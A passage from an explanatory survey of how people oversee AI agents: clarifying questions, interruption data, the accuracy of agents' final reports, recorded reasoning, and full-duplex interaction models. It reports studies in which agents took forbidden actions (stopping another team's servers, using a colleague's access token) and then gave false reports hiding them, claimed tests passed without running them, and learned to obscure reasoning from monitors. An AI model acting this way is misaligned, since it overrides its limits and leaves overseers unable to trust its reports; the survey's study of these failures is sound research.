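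An agent can't find every gap by asking questions at the start, because some gaps become visible only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with several hidden gaps. Its questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. The best time for the billing agent to ask is after it has inspected the invoices and before it copies them.

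An agent doesn't always have to stop when it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search its records for an answer, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Other work can make it better to ask sooner, because the agent can do that work while it waits. In one example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it then needs the person in half of cases. If it has one more piece of work, it should ask immediately, and the person answers in three quarters of cases.

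That policy depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. The model also assumes that every answer is correct. In the migration, the agent could ask about the invoices, rewrite queries that don't involve dates while it waits, and search the notes from earlier migrations if it still has no reply.

### How often Claude Code and its users stop the work

The best evidence on how often agents ask in ordinary use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is interactive Claude Code sessions, which show work from start to finish. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other developers use to access its models. These calls cover more kinds of agents, but Anthropic couldn't join them into sessions. To protect privacy,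 Claude classified the data and the researchers saw grouped results.

Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

These trends are compatible because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic interprets the change as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten.

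In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but the increase was slower, and on complex tasks Claude asked more often than people interrupted. The table lists the most common reasons for each kind of stop, from separate samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

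| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
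| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude might have prevented some of the interruptions that supplied context by asking for it earlier. The data can't show how many, because neither Claude nor the user may have known at the start that the information was missing.

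Under the rule, an agent should ask more often on complex tasks, since both p and L tend to be larger there. Claude did so, but that doesn't mean it asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that features such as plan mode, which prompts questions before work starts, may have affected the rates.

In the API data, people appear to be less involved in complex work. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Across all calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits.

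A wider weakness is that Claude judged the complexity of tasks and the reasons for its own stops, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. The study covers only one company's models, and the session data come almost entirely from programming, where users can test the result. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, which pushed new users towards that style of supervision. The later move to automatic review may have changed these patterns.

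### Do models notice what is missing?

Researchers can test whether agents ask when they should by removing information from a task and seeing whether the agent notices. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 real software problems from GitHub. One language model shortened each description, often removing code and error messages, and another played a user who had the full version.

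The models almost never asked questions unless their instructions required them to. When they did have to ask, the answers helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 recovered 54%.

In a separate test, the agents received either a full or a shortened description and could choose whether to ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened descriptions and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. With the stronger prompt, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask on 10% of the shortened descriptions, down from 81%, but asked needlessly on 36% of the full ones, up from none. Llama asked almost every time with the stronger prompt, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked with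 any prompt.

The models also differed in how many questions they asked and what they asked about. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen roughly six, but they got similar amounts of information. Claude usually explored the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user might not know. The simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns.

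Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, made the gaps harder to spot. They hid three to five in each of 300 tasks, for example by asking for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in up to three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67% to 1%.

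These tests are deliberately hard. The researchers kept only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking, and an agent failed a task if it left even one gap unresolved. An agent can therefore find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. In ordinary work, some guesses are right, and the operator may accept a result that isn't exactly what they had in mind.

Newer models still don't ask much. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of its attempts at information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. Every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest were unrelated to the requirements.

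A language model played the user, and 9% of its answers conflicted with the task. Attempts with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other attempts in which the agent asked. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task with and without a question, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. This comparison accounts for the fact that agents ask more often on harder tasks, which could otherwise make asking look harmful.

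### Needless questions

Simply telling an agent to ask more often tends to replace missed questions with needless ones. *Ambig-DS* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, found that a permissive prompt made agents catch more real gaps but also ask about tasks that were already fully specified. A conservative prompt reduced both. The needless questions followed patterns. On one set of tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style preferences. On another, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's were requests for modelling advice that went beyond the task.

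Too many questions can tire an operator, much as constant permission prompts do, so a fair score has to account for how many questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the share of gaps an agent finds and the share of its questions that are relevant. This score is low if either share is low. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has found 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions were relevant, so its score is 14.5%.

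A model with 32 billion parameters, trained with this kind of score as a reward, learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks. The improvement carried over between database and software work, which suggests the training taught something more general than a list of topics to ask about.

Other researchers train agents by rewarding each question according to how much its answer helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that without such a reward, models come to ask generic, safe questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a separate model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the difference becomes the reward. If someone asks for a company's tax loss and the table covers both 2018 and 2019, a question about the year gets a reward because the reply identifies the right figure,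 while a question about formatting gets little. *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead measures which kinds of missing information most affect success on software tasks, and bases its training on those.

Training can also improve the agent's estimate of p. A model is well calibrated if the things it considers 80% likely are true about 80% of the time. Suppose the billing agent is 99% sure that invoices dated 0000-00-00 are junk. With L at 30 minutes, it calculates an expected loss of 18 seconds from going on, so it doesn't ask. If agents this confident are actually wrong one time in five, the expected loss is six minutes and the agent should have asked. The rule can't correct this error because it uses the agent's estimate.

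An engineer who knows that a mistake would be serious can avoid relying on that estimate by telling the agent to ask before leaving out any record, even when it feels sure. It is more reliable to make the copying script stop at the first rejected row, so that the problem shows up even if the agent sees nothing to ask about.

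## Can an operator question an agent about its work and rely on the answer?

People notice some mistakes only after an agent has finished. Suppose a week after the billing migration, the engineer can't find a table called `customer_credits_old`. The agent's session is still open, so the engineer asks, "Why did you drop that table?" The agent replies that the table was an empty duplicate left over from a trial copy. That sounds plausible, but the engineer has to decide how much to believe.

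### Three questions in one

The reply implies that the agent dropped the table, that nobody lost anything, and that the agent did it because the table was empty. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Question | Where the evidence is | For the missing table |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The trace, and the logs of the systems the agent used | Find the command that dropped the table |
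| Is the result right? | The world outside the conversation | Restore a backup somewhere safe and see whether the table held any credits |
| Why did the agent do it? | Only partly available | See what the agent had read and written before the command |

The engineer can usually establish what the agent did from the trace. It may even show that the agent never touched the table and a colleague dropped it, even though the agent has just given a reason for dropping it. If the agent dropped the table from inside a script, the trace may show only the command that started the script, and the engineer then needs the script itself or the database's own log.

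An operator can't tell from the trace whether the agent was right to drop the table. The trace might include a query that found zero rows, but the agent could have counted rows in the wrong table, or colleagues could have added credits after the count.

The agent's reason for dropping the table is even harder to check. If the agent never counted the rows or read anything about the table's contents, it had no evidence that the table was empty, so its explanation that the table was empty looks doubtful. If it did count them, the explanation fits the trace, but the agent might have dropped the table anyway because its name ended in "old". The trace can therefore rule out some reasons without establishing the real one.

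### How much of the work a report mentions

Most operators read the agent's closing report before they ask any questions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with what coding agents had done. The data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of them come from Claude Code.

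A language model first split each report into separate claims, such as "I edited the config file". When a claim named a file or a command, a program matched it to the first tool call that contained the name. This matched 45% of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the rest.

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's tool calls. This low share reflects the reports' brevity more than any dishonesty, and few operators would want a claim for every call. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one call, so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 calls. For example, "I updated the tests" counts as one call even if the agent made twenty edits.

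The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An incomplete report was also a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where that happened omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the tool calls.

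The claims in an agent's report matter more than how much it leaves out. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, which operators most need to check. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported creating a pull request when it had only inspected an automated test run and read some files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces link each outcome claim to the action that verified it, and mark any outcome claim that no action verified.

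The study can't show how common these false claims are. The researchers checked 99 of the model's judgements by hand and found support in the log for 36 of the claims, while the model had marked 66 as supported. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims. The 36 in 99 isn't a typical rate either, because the sample included only claims that the matching program couldn't place.

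### When reports drift towards the plan

Agents in the study abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. To find out whether their reports reflected this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six kinds of action, including reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated two scores:

- **Divergence** is the share of planned steps that don't appear in the log in the planned order.
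- **Repair** is the share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

Suppose the billing agent plans to read the code, edit the queries and run the tests. Instead, it reads the code, runs a script, reads the output and runs another script. Reading and running appear in the log in the planned order but editing doesn't, so divergence is one third. The agent then reports that it edited the queries and ran the tests. Both steps are in the plan, but only running is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The measure is coarse, since running any script counts as a match for running the tests.

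In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally match the plan better than the log. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log better when agents had followed their plans exactly, and the plan better when agents had departed furthest from it.

Part of this pattern follows from how repair is scored. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be above zero. But the scoring doesn't force repair above zero when an agent abandons its plan, so the positive scores in those cases still suggest that reports drift toward the plan. The study doesn't establish why. The agents may base their summaries on the plan, or training may favour tidy accounts.

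This kind of error is easy to miss because the operator has often already read the plan. If the engineer approved a plan to copy every invoice and the agent reports that it copied every invoice, the match feels like confirmation, even though the agent may have taken the sentence from the plan.

### Asking for a more accurate report

One possible remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested several such instructions on four openly available models, using office and IT tasks with simulated tools. Every task had two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy, and that fact determined whether the agent was allowed to take a certain action. A language model compared the agents' final reports with the log.

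Agents that had read the decisive fact still took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of runs, depending on the model. The reports that followed were false 5% of the time for Gemma 4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse Glimmer.

False reports were most common when an agent acted first and then asked for permission as if it hadn't acted. In one run, Muse had to reduce a cloud bill and stopped a group of servers that another team had reserved for a customer demo. It then asked for permission to stop them, was refused, and reported that it hadn't stopped them. Across three of the models, 70% of reports were false after such a late request, compared with 8% otherwise.

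The researchers went back to the point just before the report and added one message. The table shows the share of false reports in runs with a late request for permission.

| Message before the report | Muse | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for a report | 76% | 84% | 68% |
| An instruction to claim only what the record supports and to disclose the rest | 34% | 75% | 77% |
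| A form with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action | 30% | 63% | 73% |

The transparency instruction helped Muse a lot, helped Gemma a little and made gpt-oss slightly worse. In a separate comparison, giving agents a complete and accurate activity log reduced false reports only from 80% to 71%. The agents already had the facts in their context windows, so missing information probably wasn't the main cause. A generic reminder to check the report against the actions taken increased false reports.

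The form also backfired with gpt-oss, raising false reports from 16% to 42% across all of its runs with a knowing violation. In one run, the agent had used a colleague's personal access token to export sales figures. When asked for an ordinary report, it said the export was complete and didn't mention the token. When given the form, it falsely wrote under "limitation" that no step had encountered a policy violation. The same could happen if the engineer asks "did you delete anything you shouldn't have?", because the agent will answer whether or not its answer is true.

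These percentages don't apply to ordinary work. The tasks set up opportunities to break a rule, and the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. But larger models also have reporting problems, which were part of the reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Answers that come with evidence

A designer can make an agent's account easier to check instead of trying to make it more honest. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) describe an interface for checking a web agent's answer on the pages the agent used. They first examined 96 recorded runs. On average, the agents took about 12 steps and visited five pages, but only three of the steps and two of the pages mattered for verifying the answer.

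HANSEL gives the user's question, the agent's answer and the trace to a language model, which picks out the relevant pages. HANSEL then opens those pages live, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the evidence in red. In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent has searched in Highland Park, a separate city. HANSEL opens the site with the wrong location still filled in, which an ordinary link might not do, so the user can correct it there without starting again.

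Fourteen people each did eight tasks, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer with source links. Both interfaces included the full trace, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks. When people reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it.

HANSEL's effect on accuracy is less certain. People were right in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their confidence rose clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Yet when the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still gave a wrong answer about a third of the time. Some had checked only that the agent took the steps they expected, not whether those steps were correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust the evidence too much.

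The selection of pages can also mislead. The model missed 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant. If it misses the page that exposes an error, the highlights draw the user's attention elsewhere. An empty display can still be informative, however. One agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum from memory. HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer, so the user could tell that it had no source.

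HANSEL works only for websites, and a dropped table can't be reopened like a web page. A version for database work would have to save each query's result when the query runs. If the agent then claimed the table was empty, the engineer could see the row count next to the claim, or see that there was no row count.

### Reasons recorded during the work

Evidence pages show what an agent relied on, but the engineer also wants to know why it chose to drop the table. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes that agents record their reasons as they work, in an Agent Execution Record. For every step, the record has separate fields for why the agent chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that changed its strategy.

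Their example is an agent that investigates failed database connections at a cloud company. It checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections, and finds that one is down. According to the record, this explains the failures, and the agent is abandoning its original plan so that it can investigate the machine running that listener. It eventually finds that the machine had run out of memory.

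A trace of an agent's actions might not show why it took them. An agent can make the same check in two runs, once because it is working through every layer of the system and once because it noticed a clue in an error message. If the agent records its reason before acting, it also can't tailor that reason to an engineer's complaint, as it could if asked a week later.

The record is still the agent's own account. Vispute and Kadam warn that an agent may write a coherent story that doesn't reflect how it decided, or fill in the fields with plausible but empty phrases. They argue that such records are useful anyway, as doctors' case notes are, and that researchers can test them. If an agent writes that it will rule out a network naming fault, for instance, the log should show that it checked for one.

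Vispute and Kadam also propose recording the agent's actions independently, in logs the agent can't alter. One program logs every request to the agent's tools, another logs its typed commands and a third logs changes to files. After the session, a fourth program compares these logs with the agent's own record and scores how well they agree. The comparison would catch an agent that records a search in the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn, but it can't verify the agent's reasons for its actions. They are still testing the design on different kinds of work.

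### "Why this and not that?"

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. An engineer who asks why an agent dropped a table may want to know why it didn't rename the table instead. Researchers call this a contrastive question. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a way to answer such questions for BDI agents, which choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer has written.

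One of these agents has the goal of getting coffee. It can get some from the kitchen (with a staff card), from a colleague's office or from a shop. It takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it took its own card, the full answer has six parts, including that the colleague was out and that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the method leaves out whatever applies equally to both options. The answer then has two parts, which are that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one.

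People had mixed reactions to the shorter answers. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 participants who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each participant received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. All participants later compared the two kinds of explanation in six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

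Participants given contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than those given full explanations. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than participants given no explanation. In two scenarios, participants given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those given none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce trust.

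An explanation of why an agent did one thing rather than another has to use the alternative the person has in mind. One explanation addressed why a robot didn't flip a pancake by tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who never expected a toss would have learned little from it. Winikoff therefore recommends letting the user name the alternative.

The study measured trust and perceived understanding, not whether people could detect a mistake. Winikoff's software also differs from a language model because it calculates an explanation from the same structure of goals and plans that the agent used to choose its action. A language model has no such structure, so a contrastive question only makes its answer narrower. A narrower answer can still help the engineer. If the agent says it dropped the table instead of renaming it because nothing used the table, the engineer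 can search the code for the table's name.

### What drove the action

When an operator asks a language model why it did something, the model generates new text from what is in its context window. Nothing guarantees that this text reflects the computation that produced the action. If the context has since been compacted, the model may no longer have the original steps to work from.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than an answer given afterward because it can influence the action, but it may be incomplete. Fayyazi and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning omitted what had driven their behavior. They also cite evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to obscure that reasoning.

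Operators often can't read an agent's full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions in SWE-chat contain any reasoning, and the median length of that reasoning is 40 characters, which suggests that the tools saved summaries.

Reasoning that reveals a problem is still worth acting on. Before Muse asked for permission to stop the servers, it wrote in its reasoning that it had already stopped them without permission and that this broke the policy. Muse hid this when it wrote its final report. Reasoning that reveals no problem is much weaker evidence that there was none, because the model may not have written down what mattered.

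Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Reading a model's internal states might provide a warning that doesn't depend on what the model writes. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, this predicted false reports better than monitoring the written reasoning did when agents had been told not to mention permissions in that reasoning. However, operators of commercial models don't normally have access to the model's internal states. The warning also doesn't explain why the agent acted.

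The engineer can learn more about the reason by experiment. Fayyazi and colleagues' paired tasks differ in only one fact, so a consistent difference in the agent's behaviour shows that the fact matters. The engineer could do the same with a copy of the database from before the drop, running the agent several times from the same point, sometimes with an empty table and sometimes with 500 credits in it. If the agent drops the table in nine of ten runs either way, but in only one of ten when the table is renamed `customer_credits`, the name probably mattered more than the emptiness the agent gave as its reason. The experiment needs saved copies of the data and the conversation, and the engineer would have to repeat it after any change of model.

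## What changes when a model can listen while it acts?

An engineer who sees an agent about to delete a database table may want to ask, "Wait, what's in that one?" With text-based steering, the model doesn't receive the question until the next time it is called. A real-time interaction model takes in speech, video and text continuously, and can respond while the person is still talking. This removes the delay in the conversation, but there may still be a delay before the agent changes what it is doing.

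### The argument against taking turns

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* argued in May 2026 for models that can listen while they act. A turn-based model can't perceive what the user is doing until they finish typing or speaking, and it takes in nothing new while it generates its reply. The company argues that this limits how much of a person's knowledge, intent and judgement reaches the model, and how much of the model's work the person can understand. It compares this to settling a crucial disagreement by email instead of in person, and cites Clark and Brennan's work on grounding in support.

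The assumption behind the argument is that people can rarely specify a task completely and then leave the agent to do it. The billing engineer might see a rejected invoice scroll past and mutter, "odd, that customer still pays us". The agent needs this information, but few people would stop to type it.

The company also argues that developers should train interactivity into the model instead of adding it through the harness. Most commercial voice systems use a voice-activity detector, a small component that decides when someone has stopped speaking. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, ChatGPT's older voice mode responded when the user went silent, and it often treated a brief pause as the end of a question. A system that waits for the user to finish also can't follow an instruction such as "interrupt when I say something wrong".

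Thinking Machines Lab expects hand-built components like these to fall behind as models improve, and trained-in interactivity to get better with scale. This is a prediction, because the lab has so far published results for only one size of model. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) points out an advantage of the harness approach, which is that developers can pair any voice model with any reasoning model without further training, although the resulting system still takes turns. The paper discloses a tie to a company that uses this approach. With either approach, an emergency stop belongs outside the model.

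### Five slices of one second

The company's model, TML-Interaction-Small, works in slices of 200 milliseconds, which it calls micro-turns:

1. The user's device sends the latest 200 milliseconds of audio, video or text.
2. The server adds this slice to a sequence that it keeps in memory for the whole session.
3. The model generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech, text or silence.
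4. The output joins the same sequence, and the next slice of input follows.

Suppose the model is telling the billing engineer that it is skipping the invoices with invalid dates, and the engineer objects. This example shows one second of their conversation.

| Time | The model takes in | The model puts out |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 ms | Silence | "skip-" |
| 200–400 ms | "No," | "-ping" |
| 400–600 ms | "keep" | Silence |
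| 600–800 ms | "them" | Silence |
| 800–1,000 ms | Silence | Silence |

The model receives these ten pieces as a single sequence that alternates between input and output, so the overlap and the silences are part of its context. No separate detector decides when the engineer's turn has ended, so in the last piece the model has to judge whether the engineer has finished or is about to add "but leave the date empty".

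A model that must respond every 200 milliseconds can't also spend minutes reasoning or searching the web, as The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* explains. The interaction model therefore hands longer tasks to a second, background model, along with the full conversation. While the background model reasons and uses tools, the interaction model keeps answering the user's questions and taking new input. The background model sends back results as it produces them, and the interaction model brings them into the conversation when they fit what the user is doing.

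### Moshi and other full-duplex systems

In a "full-duplex" system, both sides can send and receive at the same time, as on a telephone. Moshi, a speech model that the research lab Kyutai introduced in 2024, already worked this way without a turn detector. So did Nvidia's PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat. Thinking Machines Lab describes all three as smaller models that focus more on speed than on intelligence.

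Its own model also takes in video and is much larger. It has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. MiniCPM-o 4.5, a similar model that OpenBMB released in February 2026, has 9 billion. Dividing the work between two models wasn't new either, and the company credits several earlier systems, including MoshiRAG, a later version of Moshi. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026) describes a system that divides the work in the same way, and its developers say they arrived at this division independently. Their interaction model has only about 8 billion parameters so that more people can run it. It uses vision as its main input and treats speech as a replaceable module.

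### Results on public benchmarks

Thinking Machines Lab's two headline results come from a benchmark it calls FD-bench. The lab's description matches the Full-Duplex-Bench series, but *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) lists a separate benchmark also named FD-Bench.

Version 1 measures, among other things, how long a model takes to start speaking after the user finishes. *DiffuPlex* (2026) counts 727 clips in Version 1, including 119 from recorded conversations that test ordinary turn-taking. TML-Interaction-Small took 0.40 seconds to respond.

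Version 1.5 tests what a model does when someone speaks over it. Its 498 examples include the user interrupting (200), the user talking to another person (100), the user saying something like "uh-huh" (98) and speech in the background (100). A good model stops for an interruption but keeps talking through an "uh-huh". TML-Interaction-Small scored 77.8.

The table compares these and other results with the best of the six rival configurations the company lists. An asterisk marks scores that used the background model.

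| Benchmark | What it tests | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1 | Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 0.57 s (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) |
| FD-bench v1.5 | Handling overlapping speech | 77.8 | 54.3 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) |
| FD-bench v3 | Completing spoken tasks that need tools | 68.0%* | 58.0% (GPT-Realtime-2) |
| QIVD | Answering spoken questions about a video | 54.0% | 59.0% (Qwen3.5 Omni) |
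| Audio MultiChallenge | Following instructions over a spoken conversation | 43.4% | 48.5% (GPT-Realtime-2) |
| BigBench Audio | Reasoning about spoken problems | 96.5%* | 96.6% (GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) |
| IFEval | Following written instructions | 89.7% | 95.2% (GPT-Realtime-2) |

The model leads on timing and overlap, though by less than some coverage suggested. VentureBeat wrote that its v1.5 score nearly doubled those of its main competitors, but the score is 66% higher than GPT-Realtime-2's at minimal reasoning and 43% higher than Gemini's. The score is an average, and the company doesn't explain how it calculated it. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) reports separate measures of a model's behaviour and speed, and found that some systems respond quickly to any input while others filter it out and keep talking. A single average can hide a weakness that matters to some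 operators, such as stopping whenever a colleague speaks nearby.

Rivals did better than TML-Interaction-Small on several tests of intelligence, mostly when they had more time to reason. Without its background model, it scored only 75.7% on BigBench Audio. It also did worse than five of the six rival configurations on QIVD. This is a concern because the model is meant to watch what its user is doing, and QIVD is the only public test in the table that uses video.

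### The company's own tests

Thinking Machines Lab argues that existing benchmarks miss much of what its model can do, so it made its own tests. In TimeSpeak, the model has to speak at set times, such as reminding someone to breathe every four seconds. In CueSpeak, it has to respond to something the user says while the user is still talking, such as supplying the right word whenever they switch languages. A language model marks an answer as correct only if both its meaning and its timing are right.

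The company also adapted three public video datasets. In the first, the model hears a request to count repetitions of an exercise and then watches the video. It passes if the last number it gives near the end is within one of the true count. In the second, it has to say "start" and "stop" as a person begins and finishes an action. In the third, it has to stay quiet until the video reveals the answer to a question.

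According to the company, no existing model could do any of the three video tasks meaningfully. A turn-based voice system might agree to count push-ups and then stay silent, because it responds only after someone speaks. The tests therefore establish a real difference in what the systems can do. They don't show how useful that difference is, since the company designed the tests around abilities that its rivals' systems lack. CueSpeak, for example, gives full marks only to a model that talks at the same time as the user.

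### Releases and independent tests since May 2026

In May, Thinking Machines Lab promised a limited preview of its interactive system within months and a wider release later in the year. The lab's *Inkling* (2026), which introduced a different model in July, still described the interactive system as one the company had previewed. There was no sign of a public release by early November.

Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* warned in May that the top labs could simply release something similar. OpenAI did so in July with GPT-Live, a full-duplex voice model for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, the model decides several times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool, and passes harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background.

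OpenAI's own figures show how much the background model contributes. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2%, compared with 0.7% for the previous voice mode, which answered without a background model. People preferred GPT-Live-1 to the older mode in 75.7% of comparisons. In September, OpenAI opened the model to other developers with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

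Independent researchers have tested other full-duplex models, but apparently not TML-Interaction-Small. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-2.1, on 4,691 short examples of conversation, just over half of them from real recordings. The researchers scored each response in two stages, checking first whether the model did the right thing at the right moment, and then whether its later behaviour was consistent with that. In one test, a model that has paused for an interruption passes the first stage if it starts speaking again, but passes the second only if it adapts what it says to the interruption.

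The nine earlier benchmarks in the comparison, including versions 1, 1.5 and 3 of Full-Duplex-Bench, cover only the first stage. The models' performance varied across kinds of action, and they were weak at following through. An operator needs both stages, because an agent that stops talking when it hears "no" but then resumes its old plan doesn't help the operator.

Even the second stage covers only conversation. To pass the "stop" tests, a model has to stop speaking when the user interrupts and stay quiet while the user continues. The tests don't check whether a task running in the background also stops.

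### Interrupting an agent while it writes code

In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a user asks the model to point out bugs as the user writes code. An engineer supervising an agent reverses these roles by watching the agent's code and interrupting when something looks wrong.

Suppose the engineer says "keep those invoices" ten seconds into the forty-second copying script. The interaction model hears this almost immediately and could say "okay" about half a second after the engineer stops talking. But the background model is running the script. Thinking Machines Lab says the two models share their context, but doesn't explain whether a spoken correction can cancel a tool call already under way. If it can't, the correction takes effect when the script ends, as a typed one would, and "okay" means only that the interaction model heard it. A more useful reply would be "The script has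 thirty seconds left. Should I stop it?" Whether the reply takes 0.40 or 1.18 seconds hardly matters for this kind of work.

The engineer could still benefit from being able to ask what an error means without interrupting the work, or to mention something they wouldn't bother to type. The interaction model could also speak up when PostgreSQL rejects the first invoice, so the engineer wouldn't have to keep watching the log. But frequent spoken warnings could tire the engineer just as permission prompts do.

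People can already direct OpenAI's agents by voice. In New Atlas' *ChatGPT Voice shifts from chatbot to proper assistant*, a journalist describes interrupting ChatGPT partway through an answer, and it followed the new instruction without losing track of the subject. He also had it compare local tyre prices and open the booking page. However, long pauses could trigger a response, and background noise could confuse it. GPT-Live also didn't support live screen sharing, so it couldn't follow along while an engineer looked through code.

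Codex gained an experimental voice mode in September. *Using voice to code with AI* (nocodefunctions), a developer's account of an hour with the mode, reports that it needs a quiet place, which suits working from home. The account gives one person's impressions and doesn't measure whether speaking helped anyone catch mistakes.

The benchmarks described here don't measure that either. Eight days after its May announcement, Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of $100,000 in *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), which lists the live steering of long-running agents among the problems to study. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of engineers the same coding agent with the same planted errors, and having one group speak while the other types. They would need to count both the errors each group catches in time and the harmless actions it interrupts.

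### Long runs and large models

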